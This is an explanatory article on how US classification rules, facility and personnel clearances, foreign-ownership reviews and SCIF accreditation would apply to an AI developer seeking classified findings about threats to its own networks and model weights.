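# Secure compartmented facilities at private company sites for classified security work

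## What a SCIF is and when security work requires one

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"), is a room or building that a US intelligence agency has accredited for the government's most closely held intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI). SCI is classified material about sources, methods or analysis, open only to people the government has formally admitted to the relevant compartment. Most private companies that host SCIFs have been defence contractors, which need them to carry out government contracts. Developers of advanced AI have a different reason to consider one, because foreign intelligence services want what they have, and the US government keeps much of what it knows about those services secret.

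An AI developer's own security engineers may need classified information to protect its systems. For example, a government team might spend a month attacking the company's network with its permission, find a way in, and classify the report describing the route. Even without such a test, an intelligence agency might learn that a foreign service is trying to reach the company's model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), and want to keep secret how it found out. In both cases, the company's engineers are the people who could fix the problem, but it must first be settled which of them may read the report and where.

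The case is hypothetical, but the threat in it is real. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a December statement from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, that it is working with the labs on defence and that foreign services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Some of these recruits presumably held security clearances in their old posts, but hiring them doesn't give a lab a place to keep classified reports.

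The government test is the more speculative half of the case. In June 2026, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NSA has a key role in the voluntary testing programme. The benchmarking measures what a model could do to other networks, and the order contains no scheme for probing the developers' own networks. Still, a developer that wanted to read a classified assessment of its own model would face the same two questions of who could read it and where.

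### What makes a finding classified

A company cannot classify anything on its own authority, and neither can most officials. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, confirms that the order still defined the rules in August 2026. The order sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with written authority must make the decision; the government must own, produce or control the information, or have had someone produce it on its behalf; the information must fall into one of eight listed categories; and the official must expect its disclosure to damage national security in a way the official can identify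 or describe.

In the opening case, a report that the company's engineers write for themselves about a hole in their own network will normally fail the second condition, however serious the hole is. The government team's report on the same hole can meet the conditions, because one of the eight categories covers vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructures relating to national security. The intelligence about the foreign service clearly falls under another category, which covers intelligence activities, sources and methods. Officials may also classify a list of individually unclassified weaknesses if the list reveals a connection that the separate items don't.

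Restating classified information does not declassify it. If an engineer paraphrases the government's report in a repair ticket, the ticket is classified too and does not belong in the company's ordinary bug tracker.

There are three levels, and the order defines each by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak:

- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
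- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

Under the order, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about whether to do so, and must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies.

### Compartments and need-to-know

SCI is an extra control added to one of the three classification levels, not a fourth level. *Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the rule for contractors in the eCFR (the government's online Code of Federal Regulations), defines it as classified national intelligence "concerning or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes" that must stay inside formal access systems set up by the Director of National Intelligence. The compartment appears as one or more suffixes after the level, according to training slides from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024).

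Information that has a classification level but no such suffix is called collateral classified information. The word "collateral" is used in practice, but the contractor rule, which defines well over a hundred terms, does not define it. Special access programmes, which departments set up for particularly sensitive projects, are also outside the collateral category, and SAME notes that their facilities follow the same building standards as SCIFs. Findings about a company's defences could in principle end up in such a programme. Threat intelligence is more likely to fall under SCI than under a special access programme, because SCI status depends on how the government obtained the information.

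Access to classified information requires a need-to-know as well as a clearance. Under the 2009 order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information. Someone who already holds the information decides, case by case, whether the person needs it. A company's head of security might have a Top Secret clearance but not need to read a given report, while a more junior network engineer who runs the affected servers does.

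For contractors the rule ties need-to-know to work on "a classified contract or program". It reads "contract" broadly enough to take in licences, grants and other agreements that require access, so an AI developer would not necessarily have to be selling the government anything. But it would probably need some agreement of that kind. Wanting to know who is attacking you is an excellent reason for reading the report, and it may not be a sufficient one. (That is an inference from the definitions. They were written with weapons suppliers in mind, and nobody drafted them for a firm that is itself the target.)

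### Where the report may go

*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 705 or ICD 705, sets the rule that makes SCIFs necessary: "All SCI must be processed, stored, used, or discussed in an accredited SCIF." The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The facility must be accredited before its first use. The rule covers conversation as well as documents, so an intelligence officer who wants to tell a company's security team what a foreign service is doing cannot do so in the boardroom if the information is SCI, even if she brings no paper.

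Collateral information is much easier to store. The eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information* lists three places where a contractor may keep it, with the approval of the agency that oversees the contractor's security: a security container (a safe) approved by the General Services Administration, a vault built to a federal standard, or an open storage area. An open storage area is a locked room where material can stay out on desks and shelves overnight. The contractor rule also uses the term "closed area" for a space holding material too large or awkward for a safe. The construction standard in the eCFR's *Open storage areas* requires permanently built walls, floor and ceiling, attached to each other so that a break-in would leave visible marks, and solid doors with an approved combination lock.

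The protection required around the safe or room depends on the level. The table combines the figures in the eCFR's *Storage* with the rule in ICD 705. "Layered security" means what the regulations call security-in-depth, a combination of measures such as fences, guards and badge checks that is sufficient to deter and detect an intruder.

| Marking on the report | Where a company may keep it | Extra protection | SCIF? |
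|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Approved safe, vault or open storage area | None | No |
| Secret | The same | None for a safe or vault. An open storage area needs layered security, plus a check every four hours or an alarm with a response within 30 minutes | No |
| Top Secret | The same | For a safe: a check every two hours, or an alarm with a response within 15 minutes, or layered security and a high-grade lock. For an open storage area: an alarm with a response within 15 minutes, or within five if there is no layered security | No |
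| Any level, with an SCI compartment | Accredited SCIF only | As ICD 705 and its standards require | Yes |

A Secret report inside a compartment needs a SCIF, but a Top Secret report outside every compartment does not. Design criteria for military buildings, hosted by the standards library EverySpec, state that SCIFs are "not necessarily required for Secret or Top Secret information". Contractors must keep their staff from discussing collateral (non-compartmented) information over unsecured telephones, in public places or anywhere else an unauthorised person could listen in, but the safeguarding rule does not require these conversations to take place in a specially accredited room.

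The sender's marking therefore determines whether the company needs a SCIF, and the company has little say in it. The two reports in the opening case would probably be marked differently. A description of a badly configured server and how to get past it need not reveal any intelligence source, so the test team could plausibly mark it Secret and leave it collateral, unless the team had used techniques that are themselves compartmented. The warning about the foreign service originates as intelligence, and at least some of it is probably SCI.

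The sender of a warning isn't entirely free to choose its classification. An analyst who writes one from existing SCI reports has to carry their markings forward, even if he disagrees with them. Another agency may have collected the intelligence and marked it so that nobody can pass it on without permission. But the analyst can write a second version that omits the source. The 2009 order encourages this by telling officials, whenever practicable, to put the classified part in an addendum or prepare a version that is unclassified or classified at the lowest possible level. An engineer may need only a short part of the warning, such as which addresses to block, which keys to replace and which machine to inspect closely. Sometimes that part can be sent without the explanation, but sometimes it can't, because the list of addresses would itself reveal to the foreign service how it had been watched.

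A company that thinks a report is over-classified can challenge the marking only if it is already an authorised holder of the report. This process is too slow to help during an intrusion. The interagency panel that hears final appeals on these challenges and on requests to declassify documents has more than 1,200 cases waiting, according to ISOO, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. An emergency exception is faster. It lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible when this is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but both the information and the number of recipients must be kept to a minimum. It is unclear whether responding to the theft of a model would count as defending the homeland, so a security team could hardly rely on this exception in its planning.

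### Four approvals, from several agencies

The government has to approve the company, its people, and its computer systems as well as the room, and these approvals are easily confused. A facility clearance, despite its name, is a decision that the company, as a legal entity, is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. A personnel clearance is the same decision about an individual, who for SCI must also meet the eligibility policy of ODNI (2008) and go through SCI indoctrination, a formal briefing and signed agreement. Accreditation is the decision that a particular room meets the SCIF standards. An authorization to operate is permission to run a particular computer system with classified data. For SCI, this authorization falls under a different directive from the one for rooms, according to ODNI's *ICD 703*.

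An engineer can open an SCI report on a screen in her own building only if she and her company are both eligible, the room is an accredited SCIF, and the computer is authorised. Under the contractor rule, a company's eligibility "does not convey authority to store classified information". Many companies hold a non-possessing clearance, which means their staff read classified material at another organisation's site and bring none of it back. A former CIA officer on the security team may be personally eligible but work for a company that isn't. An accredited SCIF without an authorised computer can be used only for paper documents and conversation.

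Partly outside this scheme, the Department of Homeland Security can share classified threat information with organisations it selects under a critical infrastructure protection programme. Its finding that an organisation is eligible is not equivalent to a facility clearance, and other agencies don't have to treat it as one.

No single office grants all four approvals. Private companies hold classified information under the National Industrial Security Program, and five bodies share responsibility for the program: the Department of War (the name used since September 2025 for the Department of Defense), the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security. Most contractors deal with the Department of War's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears companies and inspects their sites. ODNI sets the rules for SCI and,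 under a federal regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, controls access to it. The head of an intelligence agency, or an accrediting official to whom that head has delegated the power, decides whether to accredit a given SCIF. An AI developer may therefore get its clearance from one agency and classified information from another, which may well be NSA.

These bodies and rules are all American. Outside the United States, they mainly prevent a developer's offices from storing US classified information. Unless a treaty or international agreement provides otherwise, such information must stay in facilities that the US government controls, so an engineer in a London office would have to go to one of those to read the report.

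## How a private company becomes eligible, from 1993 to 2026

The US government clears companies under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which President George H. W. Bush created by executive order in January 1993. The programme was meant to make agencies' security procedures more uniform, get agencies to accept one another's decisions, and cut duplicate requirements so that security would cost less without becoming weaker. The National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18,2026* (2026) records Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), telling the programme's advisory committee that these priorities "still feel vital and necessary". Thomas traced the programme to the Cold War and gave the example of the proximity fuse, which sets off a warhead when it is near its target. Julius Rosenberg, a government inspector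 who spied for the Soviet Union, stole the design from Emerson Radio. By Thomas's account, the design later helped a Soviet missile bring down an American U-2 spy plane.

The detailed requirements used to be in a Defense Department manual. The notice *32 CFR p117 National Industrial Security Prog Op Manual NISPOM 2020* (2020) made the manual a federal rule, 32 CFR Part 117, effective 24 February 2021. The rule is meant to protect government secrets held by companies. An AI developer that wants to read government findings about its own defences is mainly trying to protect itself, and several steps in getting a facility clearance are poorly suited to that purpose.

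### Finding a sponsor

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a sponsor, which must be either a government contracting activity (the part of an agency that handles purchasing) or a contractor that already has a clearance. The sponsor can act as soon as the company needs classified information to take part in the work, even if the company is still competing for a contract. DCSA, or whichever agency is responsible, must then find that the company needs access "in connection with a legitimate USG or foreign government requirement" and that access is consistent with national security.

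A defence supplier's contract establishes the requirement. An AI developer could rely on a looser arrangement, because the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), which sets rules for agencies, counts even memoranda of understanding, programmes and projects as "contracts or agreements". But the requirement has to be the government's, so an agency would probably have to decide that the government needs the company to know about vulnerabilities in its own network.

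The closest fit is a limited clearance, which covers "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance" and only the requesting agency's information. A government warning about an intrusion could plausibly be such a circumstance, although the regulation gives no examples. The agency would have to show a compelling need, explain why it wanted a limited clearance and formally accept the risk. The company would still have to meet all the other conditions, and DCSA would end the clearance once the need had passed. If two agencies each had information to share, the company would need two limited clearances.

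The request would also have to come from the office that does the buying. Analysts who track a foreign intelligence service don't normally buy anything, so they would presumably have to persuade the colleagues who do.

The sponsoring agency writes a contract security classification specification, usually on form DD 254. The specification lists the level of classification, any special access involved, and where the company will read or store the material. DCSA approves storage at a company's site based on this specification. A developer therefore can't obtain a SCIF just by offering to pay for one. An agency must first want classified material kept at the developer's site. Otherwise the company gets a non-possessing clearance, and its staff must read the material in someone else's facility.

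### Why sponsors are scarce

The fullest evidence on how companies get through this process is MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), made public in 2026. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, carried out the study for the Pentagon office in charge of intelligence and security. Between July and November 2025, it used interviews, questionnaires and focus groups to collect the experiences of 105 organisations: 65 defence contractors (12 of them universities), 21 firms that sell security services, 14 industry councils and consortiums, and only five companies new to defence work.

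The report also gives a much larger figure of 6,734 companies, but this includes thousands of firms that the service providers and councils represent, so it is not the number of companies MITRE questioned. The researchers deliberately focused on industry's difficulties and interviewed few officials. Some of the service providers also earn their income from the complexity they described. The study is good evidence of the problems companies face, but weaker evidence of how common those problems are.

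Six interviewees told MITRE that agencies' contracting staff were unprepared to sponsor companies or didn't know how. The reasons they gave included lack of time, lack of training and a preference for leaving the job to large contractors. Companies of all sizes reported that agencies rarely issue the DD 254 before they award a contract, which leaves newcomers without the usual proof that they need access. One interviewee said that a company can't bid without a facility clearance but can't get one until it wins a contract.

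An AI developer that isn't bidding for a contract would have a more unusual version of this problem, because it can't show that it needs a classified report if nobody is allowed to tell it the report exists. In practice, an official who has already read the report would have to start the process.

A cleared contractor can sponsor the company instead, and some interviewees found this more efficient. Smaller firms complained that large contractors prefer partners who already have a clearance, and that a sponsored firm gives up part of its margin and may have to expose its intellectual property. A cloud provider or defence company that uses an AI developer's models could perhaps sponsor the developer. The developer would then be cleared for the sponsor's classified work, which is unlikely to include intelligence about attacks on the developer.

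### Routes without a facility clearance

Executive Order 13691, issued in February 2015, gave companies with no classified contract a way to become eligible. Under the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, the Department of Homeland Security shares classified cybersecurity information with employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure. This arrangement is much closer to what an AI developer would want, since these companies need the information to defend systems they run. A senior executive signs a security agreement with the department, and the company names a cleared point of contact. The department decides which employees are eligible and takes on duties like those of a company's own security officer, according to CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*, a copy of the relevant section of the rule.

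The eCFR defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety, and gives banks and power plants as examples. A developer could argue that its models or data centres qualify, but the department would have to agree.

The programme is also open only to companies that don't need to store classified information, have no other agreement requiring access to it, and are not already cleared. It could therefore let a few of a developer's engineers read a warning on government premises, but it couldn't lead to a SCIF at the developer's own site. A developer that already does classified work for a military customer could not use it.

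The Pentagon has a smaller scheme, the DOD Enhanced Security Program, for classified conversations with outside experts and senior leaders whose companies have no facility clearance. It only covers information up to Secret, so it might allow them to see a government team's report on a badly configured server but not SCI. None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it. When MITRE described it, they called it a great idea but saw little value in it, because most of the work they had in mind was Top Secret. MITRE recommends raising the limit to Top Secret, though it notes that an interim Top Secret clearance under the scheme takes about 180 days.

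### Officers, managers and subsidiaries

A sponsored company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. It must also fill three posts, according to the eCFR. The senior management official is in charge of the company. The facility security officer runs its security programme from day to day, and the insider threat program senior official is responsible for detecting employees who might misuse their access. The last two must be US citizens and employees of the company.

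All three need personal clearances. At an AI developer, the first would ordinarily be the chief executive, whose inability or refusal to get a clearance would block the application. DCSA can also require clearances for other directors and managers with influence over the company. Some of them can stay uncleared if the company formally excludes them from classified information.

None of the three officers has to know anything about computer security. MITRE considers this a gap and recommends requiring a fourth officer, an information system security manager. The rule currently requires one only at companies that process classified information on their own computers. An AI developer would probably already have a suitable person, but that person would still have to be a citizen and pass the investigation.

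The rules allow a developer to set up a subsidiary for classified work to keep that work separate from its main business. If the subsidiary does all the classified work, DCSA may formally exclude the parent instead of clearing it. But a parent and subsidiary can share classified information only if both are cleared for it. If an excluded parent owned the network and employed the engineers, its subsidiary could not give it classified findings about how an attacker had got in. This structure may be sensible for a company that sells classified services, but it does not serve one that wants findings about itself unless the engineers who would fix the problem work for the subsidiary.

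### Getting the application through

The application is a package of corporate records, forms and requests for background investigations. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and sends back 67% as incomplete, according to Jones in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a recruitment site for cleared workers. That isn't a strong source, but officials similarly told MITRE that more than half of first submissions had errors or missing documents. Companies didn't dispute the error rate but complained that DCSA finds the mistakes one at a time, so each correction leads to another request. Jones quotes DCSA as "unable to provide a timeline".

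DCSA can grant an interim clearance at its discretion while investigations continue. An agency may also sign an agreement with a company before the company is cleared, but the company can't start the classified part of the work until it is.

Clearing one office doesn't automatically clear the others. A large contractor that DCSA already knew told MITRE that clearing a new site took a little over seven months on average after it submitted the package, with a range of one to 17 months. A developer with security staff in San Francisco and Washington would need to decide early which office should receive the material.

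Confusion over the term "facility clearance" also wastes time. MITRE describes a company that an intelligence agency had already found eligible. When a military department asked the company about its facility clearance, it didn't realise it had the equivalent and went through the entire process again. MITRE wants the Pentagon to say "entity clearance" instead, partly because newcomers assume they must pay for a secure building before they can be cleared.

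To keep its clearance, a company must continue to need it. The regulation sets no time limit, but under a government training guide, DCSA should end a company's eligibility if it has neither done nor sought classified work for 12 months. MITRE proposes extending this period to five years. A developer that reads one report and then hears nothing for two years would then keep its clearance instead of having to start again when the next warning comes.

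### Foreign investors

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is likely to be the most awkward part of the process for an AI developer. Under the eCFR, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The power counts even if it isn't used, and it can come from shares, a contract or the right to appoint a director. A "foreign interest" can be a foreign government, a foreign company, or any person who isn't a US citizen or national, including an investor or co-founder who lives in California on a green card.

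The company declares its foreign ties on the SF 328 certificate. DCSA weighs these alongside factors such as the sensitivity of the information, any record of espionage, and any foreign government ownership. If DCSA finds the company to be under FOCI, the company is ineligible until they agree on measures to mitigate the FOCI. When the FOCI comes from ownership, the choice of measure depends mainly on how much power the foreign owner has. The table summarises the measures in the eCFR, including when access to SCI requires an additional finding.

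| Measure | Foreign holder's position | What the company must do | Extra finding for SCI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a seat | Identify the foreign holders and certify that they will have no access to classified information or influence over classified work | No |
| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, but no effective control | Appoint at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director | No |
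| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | Let the owner keep a voice on the board but not a majority | Usually yes |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Effective ownership or control | Hand the foreign owner's votes to cleared US citizens whom DCSA approves | No |

The extra finding is a national interest determination. The company cannot access SCI unless ODNI agrees to the determination, even if DCSA is satisfied. The 2021 rule exempted certain companies within the "National Technology and Industrial Base", a legal grouping of the United States and some close allies, from this requirement.

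AI developers typically raise money in large rounds from venture funds and technology companies, and sometimes from foreign state funds. Most foreign investors would probably hold minority stakes without board seats, which a board resolution could address. An investor with a right to a board seat would make a security control agreement more likely. Only a foreign owner with effective control would require either of the stricter arrangements. The rights attached to an investment matter more than its size, so a developer that expects to seek a clearance could avoid trouble by reading its shareholder agreements before it finds a sponsor.

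When foreign influence comes from something other than ownership, the remedies include changing a loan agreement, reducing foreign income or separating the part of the company that does classified work. These could disrupt an AI developer's business more than appointing an outside director would, particularly if it has a large foreign customer or a data centre deal with a foreign partner.

The formal agreements also create continuing work. A special security agreement requires a committee of cleared directors to oversee compliance, an annual certification and an annual meeting with DCSA. DCSA may also require a plan for controlling technology or electronic communications.

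In exceptional cases, an agency can ask DCSA to grant limited eligibility without any mitigation if the agency accepts the risk. This option isn't available for SCI or Top Secret information if a foreign government owns or controls the company. The critical infrastructure programme has a separate procedure, under which Homeland Security can sponsor a company under FOCI if the other four responsible bodies accept its proposed measures and the information is releasable to the country involved.

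Companies complain most about the SF 328 and the review that follows. They told MITRE that completing and maintaining the form takes months, that the review and mitigation commonly take 40 weeks or more, and that final approval of agreements and their supporting plans can take years. A revised version of the form has raised new questions about how far down its chains of suppliers and investors a company must report, and what counts as a "material change". Companies also want the form's terms to match ordinary business usage. MITRE recommends training DCSA's staff in venture capital, private equity, seed investors and the effect of dilution on a shareholding, all of which an AI developer's finance department handles routinely.

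Another complaint is that purchasing officials sometimes count any foreign tie against a company, even after DCSA has approved measures to deal with it. MITRE recommends that only DCSA receive the form.

A fast-growing company would have particular trouble keeping its record up to date. Cleared companies must report changes in ownership, key managers and sites through a DCSA computer system. Once a company submits a change, it cannot submit another until DCSA approves the first, which can take from a few days to more than a year. A developer that reported a funding round in March could easily be unable to report a new director in May. To avoid such delays, some companies wait and report several changes together, so the government learns of them late. Officials expected a replacement system in about mid to late 2027.

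### Clearing the engineers

The company's engineers need personal clearances, and the rules for SCI are stricter than those for other classified information. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) limits SCI access to US citizens. Only the Director of National Intelligence or a designee can make an exception, which requires a letter showing a compelling need. A developer that recruits internationally would therefore have to exclude some of its security team from work involving SCI.

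Foreign relatives are less of an obstacle. An engineer with a close family member who isn't a US citizen may still be eligible if the head of an intelligence agency judges the risk manageable. The exception stays on the engineer's record, though, and agencies have to accept one another's decisions only when those decisions carry no condition or waiver. So an engineer whom NSA approved despite a foreign spouse might have to persuade the next agency too. Agencies can also require a polygraph test, and all their decisions are discretionary.

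Temporary access to SCI is possible for up to a year, but only during a national emergency, hostilities involving US personnel, or exceptional circumstances in which "official functions must be performed". Defending a private company's network is not clearly an official function, so a developer couldn't rely on this provision to get its engineers briefed during an intrusion.

Agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, against a goal of 114 days (Czyz, 2026). The figure comes from *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to a House subcommittee by a director at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers the whole clearance process across government but omits the slowest 10% of cases, so an engineer could wait much longer. Average times had lengthened since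 fiscal year 2022.

The government has been trying to fix this since 2018 with a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which depends partly on a new computer system for background investigations. The Pentagon first expected that system in 2019. From fiscal year 2017 through fiscal year 2024, it spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it was meant to replace. It projected spending another $2.2 billion from fiscal year 2025 through fiscal year 2031 and planned to finish development by the end of fiscal year 2027. Czyz found that the latest cost estimate was reliable but the schedule was not.

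Recruits from the intelligence agencies may be quicker to clear. Government interviewees told MITRE that a person who leaves cleared work can currently return within five years without a full new investigation, although an older Pentagon manual allows only two. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearances. Some complete a transfer in days, but others have kept people with current clearances waiting more than a year, sometimes for a second polygraph. A former CIA officer on a developer's security team would have a head start, but perhaps a smaller one with an agency other than the CIA.

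### The wait for SCI indoctrination

An engineer who has been approved for SCI can't read any until she has attended a short indoctrination briefing. Companies told MITRE that appointments are often a week or more after approval and usually at government sites, some of them across the country. MITRE estimates that industry loses 100,000 hours a year to these waits. The estimate assumes that 10,000 contractor employees are indoctrinated each year and that a quarter of them wait an extra five working days.

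Contractors used to give many of these briefings themselves. A July 2023 Pentagon memorandum confirmed that a company's own special security officer may give them under a valid contract, if a government security officer delegates the authority. Interviewees reported that government officers were unwilling to delegate it. Industry asked the Pentagon in May 2025 to help expand the practice, and the request was still open in March 2026, according to the National Archives transcript. A developer without a contract or similar agreement would presumably still have to use the government's appointments.

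The limit on how many people can have access can be a bigger constraint than the briefing. Defence programmes limit how many of a contractor's corporate staff, including IT, human resources and the chief information officer, may have access to SCI. Companies told MITRE that they swap people on and off the list, sometimes weekly, so that engineers working on the contract and the staff who support them can take turns. An AI developer's security engineers would probably count as support staff under any ordinary defence contract, because they protect the company rather than deliver what the government is buying. An agency that wanted them to read its findings would have to reserve places for them.

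## The 2010 standard and how a SCIF is accredited

Even when a company and its engineers are all eligible for SCI, they still need a room that an intelligence agency has accredited. The rules date from 26 May 2010, when ODNI issued ICD 705 to replace Director of Central Intelligence Directive 6/9 (DCID 6/9), including its manual and all its annexes. ODNI also withdrew three policy memoranda from 2005 to 2007 that had amended DCID 6/9.

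ODNI issued ICD 705 because agencies would not always accept rooms that other agencies had approved, so a contractor with two intelligence customers could end up building twice. The directive sets the same physical and technical requirements for every SCIF and requires agencies to build and run their SCIFs so that other agencies can use them. Two standards followed in September 2010. ICS 705-1 covers the room itself, and ICS 705-2, ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), covers approving and sharing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) noted that the number of SCIFs was not public but was likely in the thousands.

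ODNI has since revised ICS 705-2. An archived ODNI list of standards gives a version dated 22 December 2016, and a Marine Corps message (2024) cites one dated 28 March 2022. Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, a summary by a firm that builds and advises on secure rooms, describes the two main changes in the latest version as expiry dates for accreditations and more discretion to reopen closed rooms. The basic steps seem to have changed little, since SAME's 2024 training slides describe much the same process as the 2010 text.

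### Who can approve a room

Under ICD 705, the head of an intelligence agency may name only one accrediting official. That official can delegate decisions about particular SCIFs but remains responsible for those decisions, so the person who visits a developer's office may be a designee.

Under ICD 705, a company cannot accredit its own SCIF. But contractors that follow DCSA's procedure have been able to approve their own open storage areas for collateral information since January 2026, according to the National Archives transcript of remarks by Christopher Stolkey, an industry member of the NISP's advisory committee, at its March meeting.

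Most of the paperwork starts with the site security manager, who oversees security during construction and may already work on the site. The accrediting official decides whether the manager's role is full-time. A certified TEMPEST technical authority, a government specialist in stray electronic signals, advises on whether the room needs protection against them. Once the room is running, a SCIF security officer manages it.

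The table combines the roles given in ICS 705-2, SAME's slides, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the detailed manual for applying the two standards.

| Stage | Who prepares it or carries it out | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Design concept, with a pre-construction checklist | Site security manager | Accrediting official |
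| Construction security plan | Site security manager | Accrediting official, before the award of the building contract |
| Final design | The company and its designers | Accrediting official, before building starts |
| TEMPEST checklist | Site security manager | TEMPEST authority, who reports to the accrediting official |
| Fixed facility checklist | Site security manager | Accrediting official |
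| Operating procedures and emergency plan | SCIF security officer | Accrediting official |
| Inspection of the finished room | Accrediting official or designee | Accrediting official |
| Search for listening devices, if required | Government technical team | Accrediting official |
| Accreditation letter | Accrediting official | Accrediting official, on behalf of the agency head |

### From mission need to inspection

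The process begins with a mission need. A Marine Corps unit that wants a temporary SCIF must submit a concept approval request that includes a mission justification, and a company's permanent room would presumably need something equivalent. As with the facility clearance, the need must be the government's. An agency sponsoring an AI developer would probably have to explain why it can't use a government building nearby.

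The Technical Specifications advise settling the security plans with the accrediting official before anyone designs the room, orders materials or signs contracts. A developer that fits out a windowless room before finding an agency may have to pull the walls down. Buying a prefabricated room doesn't avoid this risk, because the Technical Specifications warn that makers' claims to meet SCIF standards may be inaccurate.

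At this early stage, the accrediting official and the site security manager assess the risk by considering who might attack the room, what weaknesses it has, how likely an attack is and how much harm a loss would do. The Technical Specifications call it "critical" to identify the building's other occupants and its neighbours, but officials may not unlawfully collect information on Americans to do this. A developer that rents six floors of a shared office tower should therefore expect questions about the other tenants.

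Planning documents for a SCIF can become classified. Some of the threat assessments that officials use are secret, and a document that links one of them to the SCIF's location normally takes on the same classification. A developer's property team might therefore not be allowed to read the reason for a change to its own floor plan.

The construction security plan explains how the company will protect the room during construction. It covers who may enter the site, how guards check them, and how the company handles the drawings. The site security manager inspects the work periodically and must tell the accrediting official about any violation within three business days. These precautions apply before any classified information arrives because a microphone hidden in a wall during construction could record classified conversations later.

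The TEMPEST authority reviews the plans and recommends any countermeasures, preferably early enough to include them in the design. According to SAME, the accrediting official usually waits for this review before processing the fixed facility checklist. This can delay a project. Kathy Andrews, who spoke for industry on physical security in ISOO's *Transcript of the 74th Meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy* (2025), said the government was short of TEMPEST specialists and asked it to accept tests by qualified people working for companies.

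The fixed facility checklist describes the finished room in detail, including how the builders fastened any metal mesh to the wall studs and how every unclassified telephone system is set up. It also lists outside connections to the lighting, power and heating controls. In a modern office, these systems often have remote maintenance links, and the company must disclose the links and explain how it prevents misuse.

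The SCIF security officer writes operating procedures specific to the room, covering topics such as visitors, alarms and locking up. The emergency plan covers fire, civil unrest and alarm failures, and how to let firefighters in without exposing classified material. ICS 705-2 requires the accrediting official to review both documents, along with the checklist, the construction security plan and any waiver requests.

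The accrediting official or a designee then inspects the room. For a new SCIF or a major renovation, the official can also require a technical surveillance countermeasures inspection, which is a search for hidden listening devices and similar equipment. Only teams that a government body has set up or sponsored may do these inspections in a SCIF. An AI developer that pays a private firm to sweep its boardroom for bugs couldn't use the same firm in its SCIF unless a government body sponsored the team.

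### The accreditation letter

If the room passes, the accrediting official issues a letter on behalf of the agency head. Under the 2010 text of ICS 705-2, it must state:

- the SCIF's identity, by number, location or both;
- the type of SCIF, such as open storage or closed storage (where staff must lock SCI in safes);
- the acoustic requirements, including whether people may discuss SCI in the room and whether they may use amplified sound, as in a video conference;
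- the date on which the accreditation takes effect;
- that the SCIF meets all physical and technical security standards;
- any waivers, with the standard that the room exceeds or fails to meet and, if it fails, when the agency expects it to comply.

Since 2022, the letter has also had to give an expiry date where one applies, according to Adamo Security. The firm says the date depends on when the contract is due to end, and that a company wanting an extension must ask at least 30 days before the accreditation expires.

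The letter limits what a security team can do in the room. If it approves the room only for reading, an intelligence officer can't brief the developer's engineers there. If it approves closed storage, the engineers can't leave a diagram of an intrusion on the wall overnight. A developer should work out how its staff would use the room before it agrees on the concept with the agency, since changing the use later may require building work.

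An official can also grant interim accreditation, which SAME says allows equipment to be moved in before the final decision. Staff may install classified computers only after the room is accredited, and the authorization to operate them follows.

### Mitigations and waivers

Some rooms, particularly in existing buildings, can't match the suggested designs exactly. The accrediting official can approve a different method if it protects the room at least as well as the standard one, and must document that judgement. The Technical Specifications call such a method a mitigation, and the room still counts as meeting the standard. A few requirements allow no substitute; the combination lock, for example, must be a model the government has tested.

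If a room falls short of the standard and no mitigation makes up the difference, the agency needs a waiver. The accrediting official can request one but can't grant it. The request must explain the mission need and list each departure from the standard. The agency head, or a single senior official to whom the head has delegated the power, makes the decision. ICD 705 forbids that person from also being the accrediting official, which makes it harder for an official who is eager to open a room to excuse its faults. The agency must report the waiver to ODNI within 30 days of granting it.

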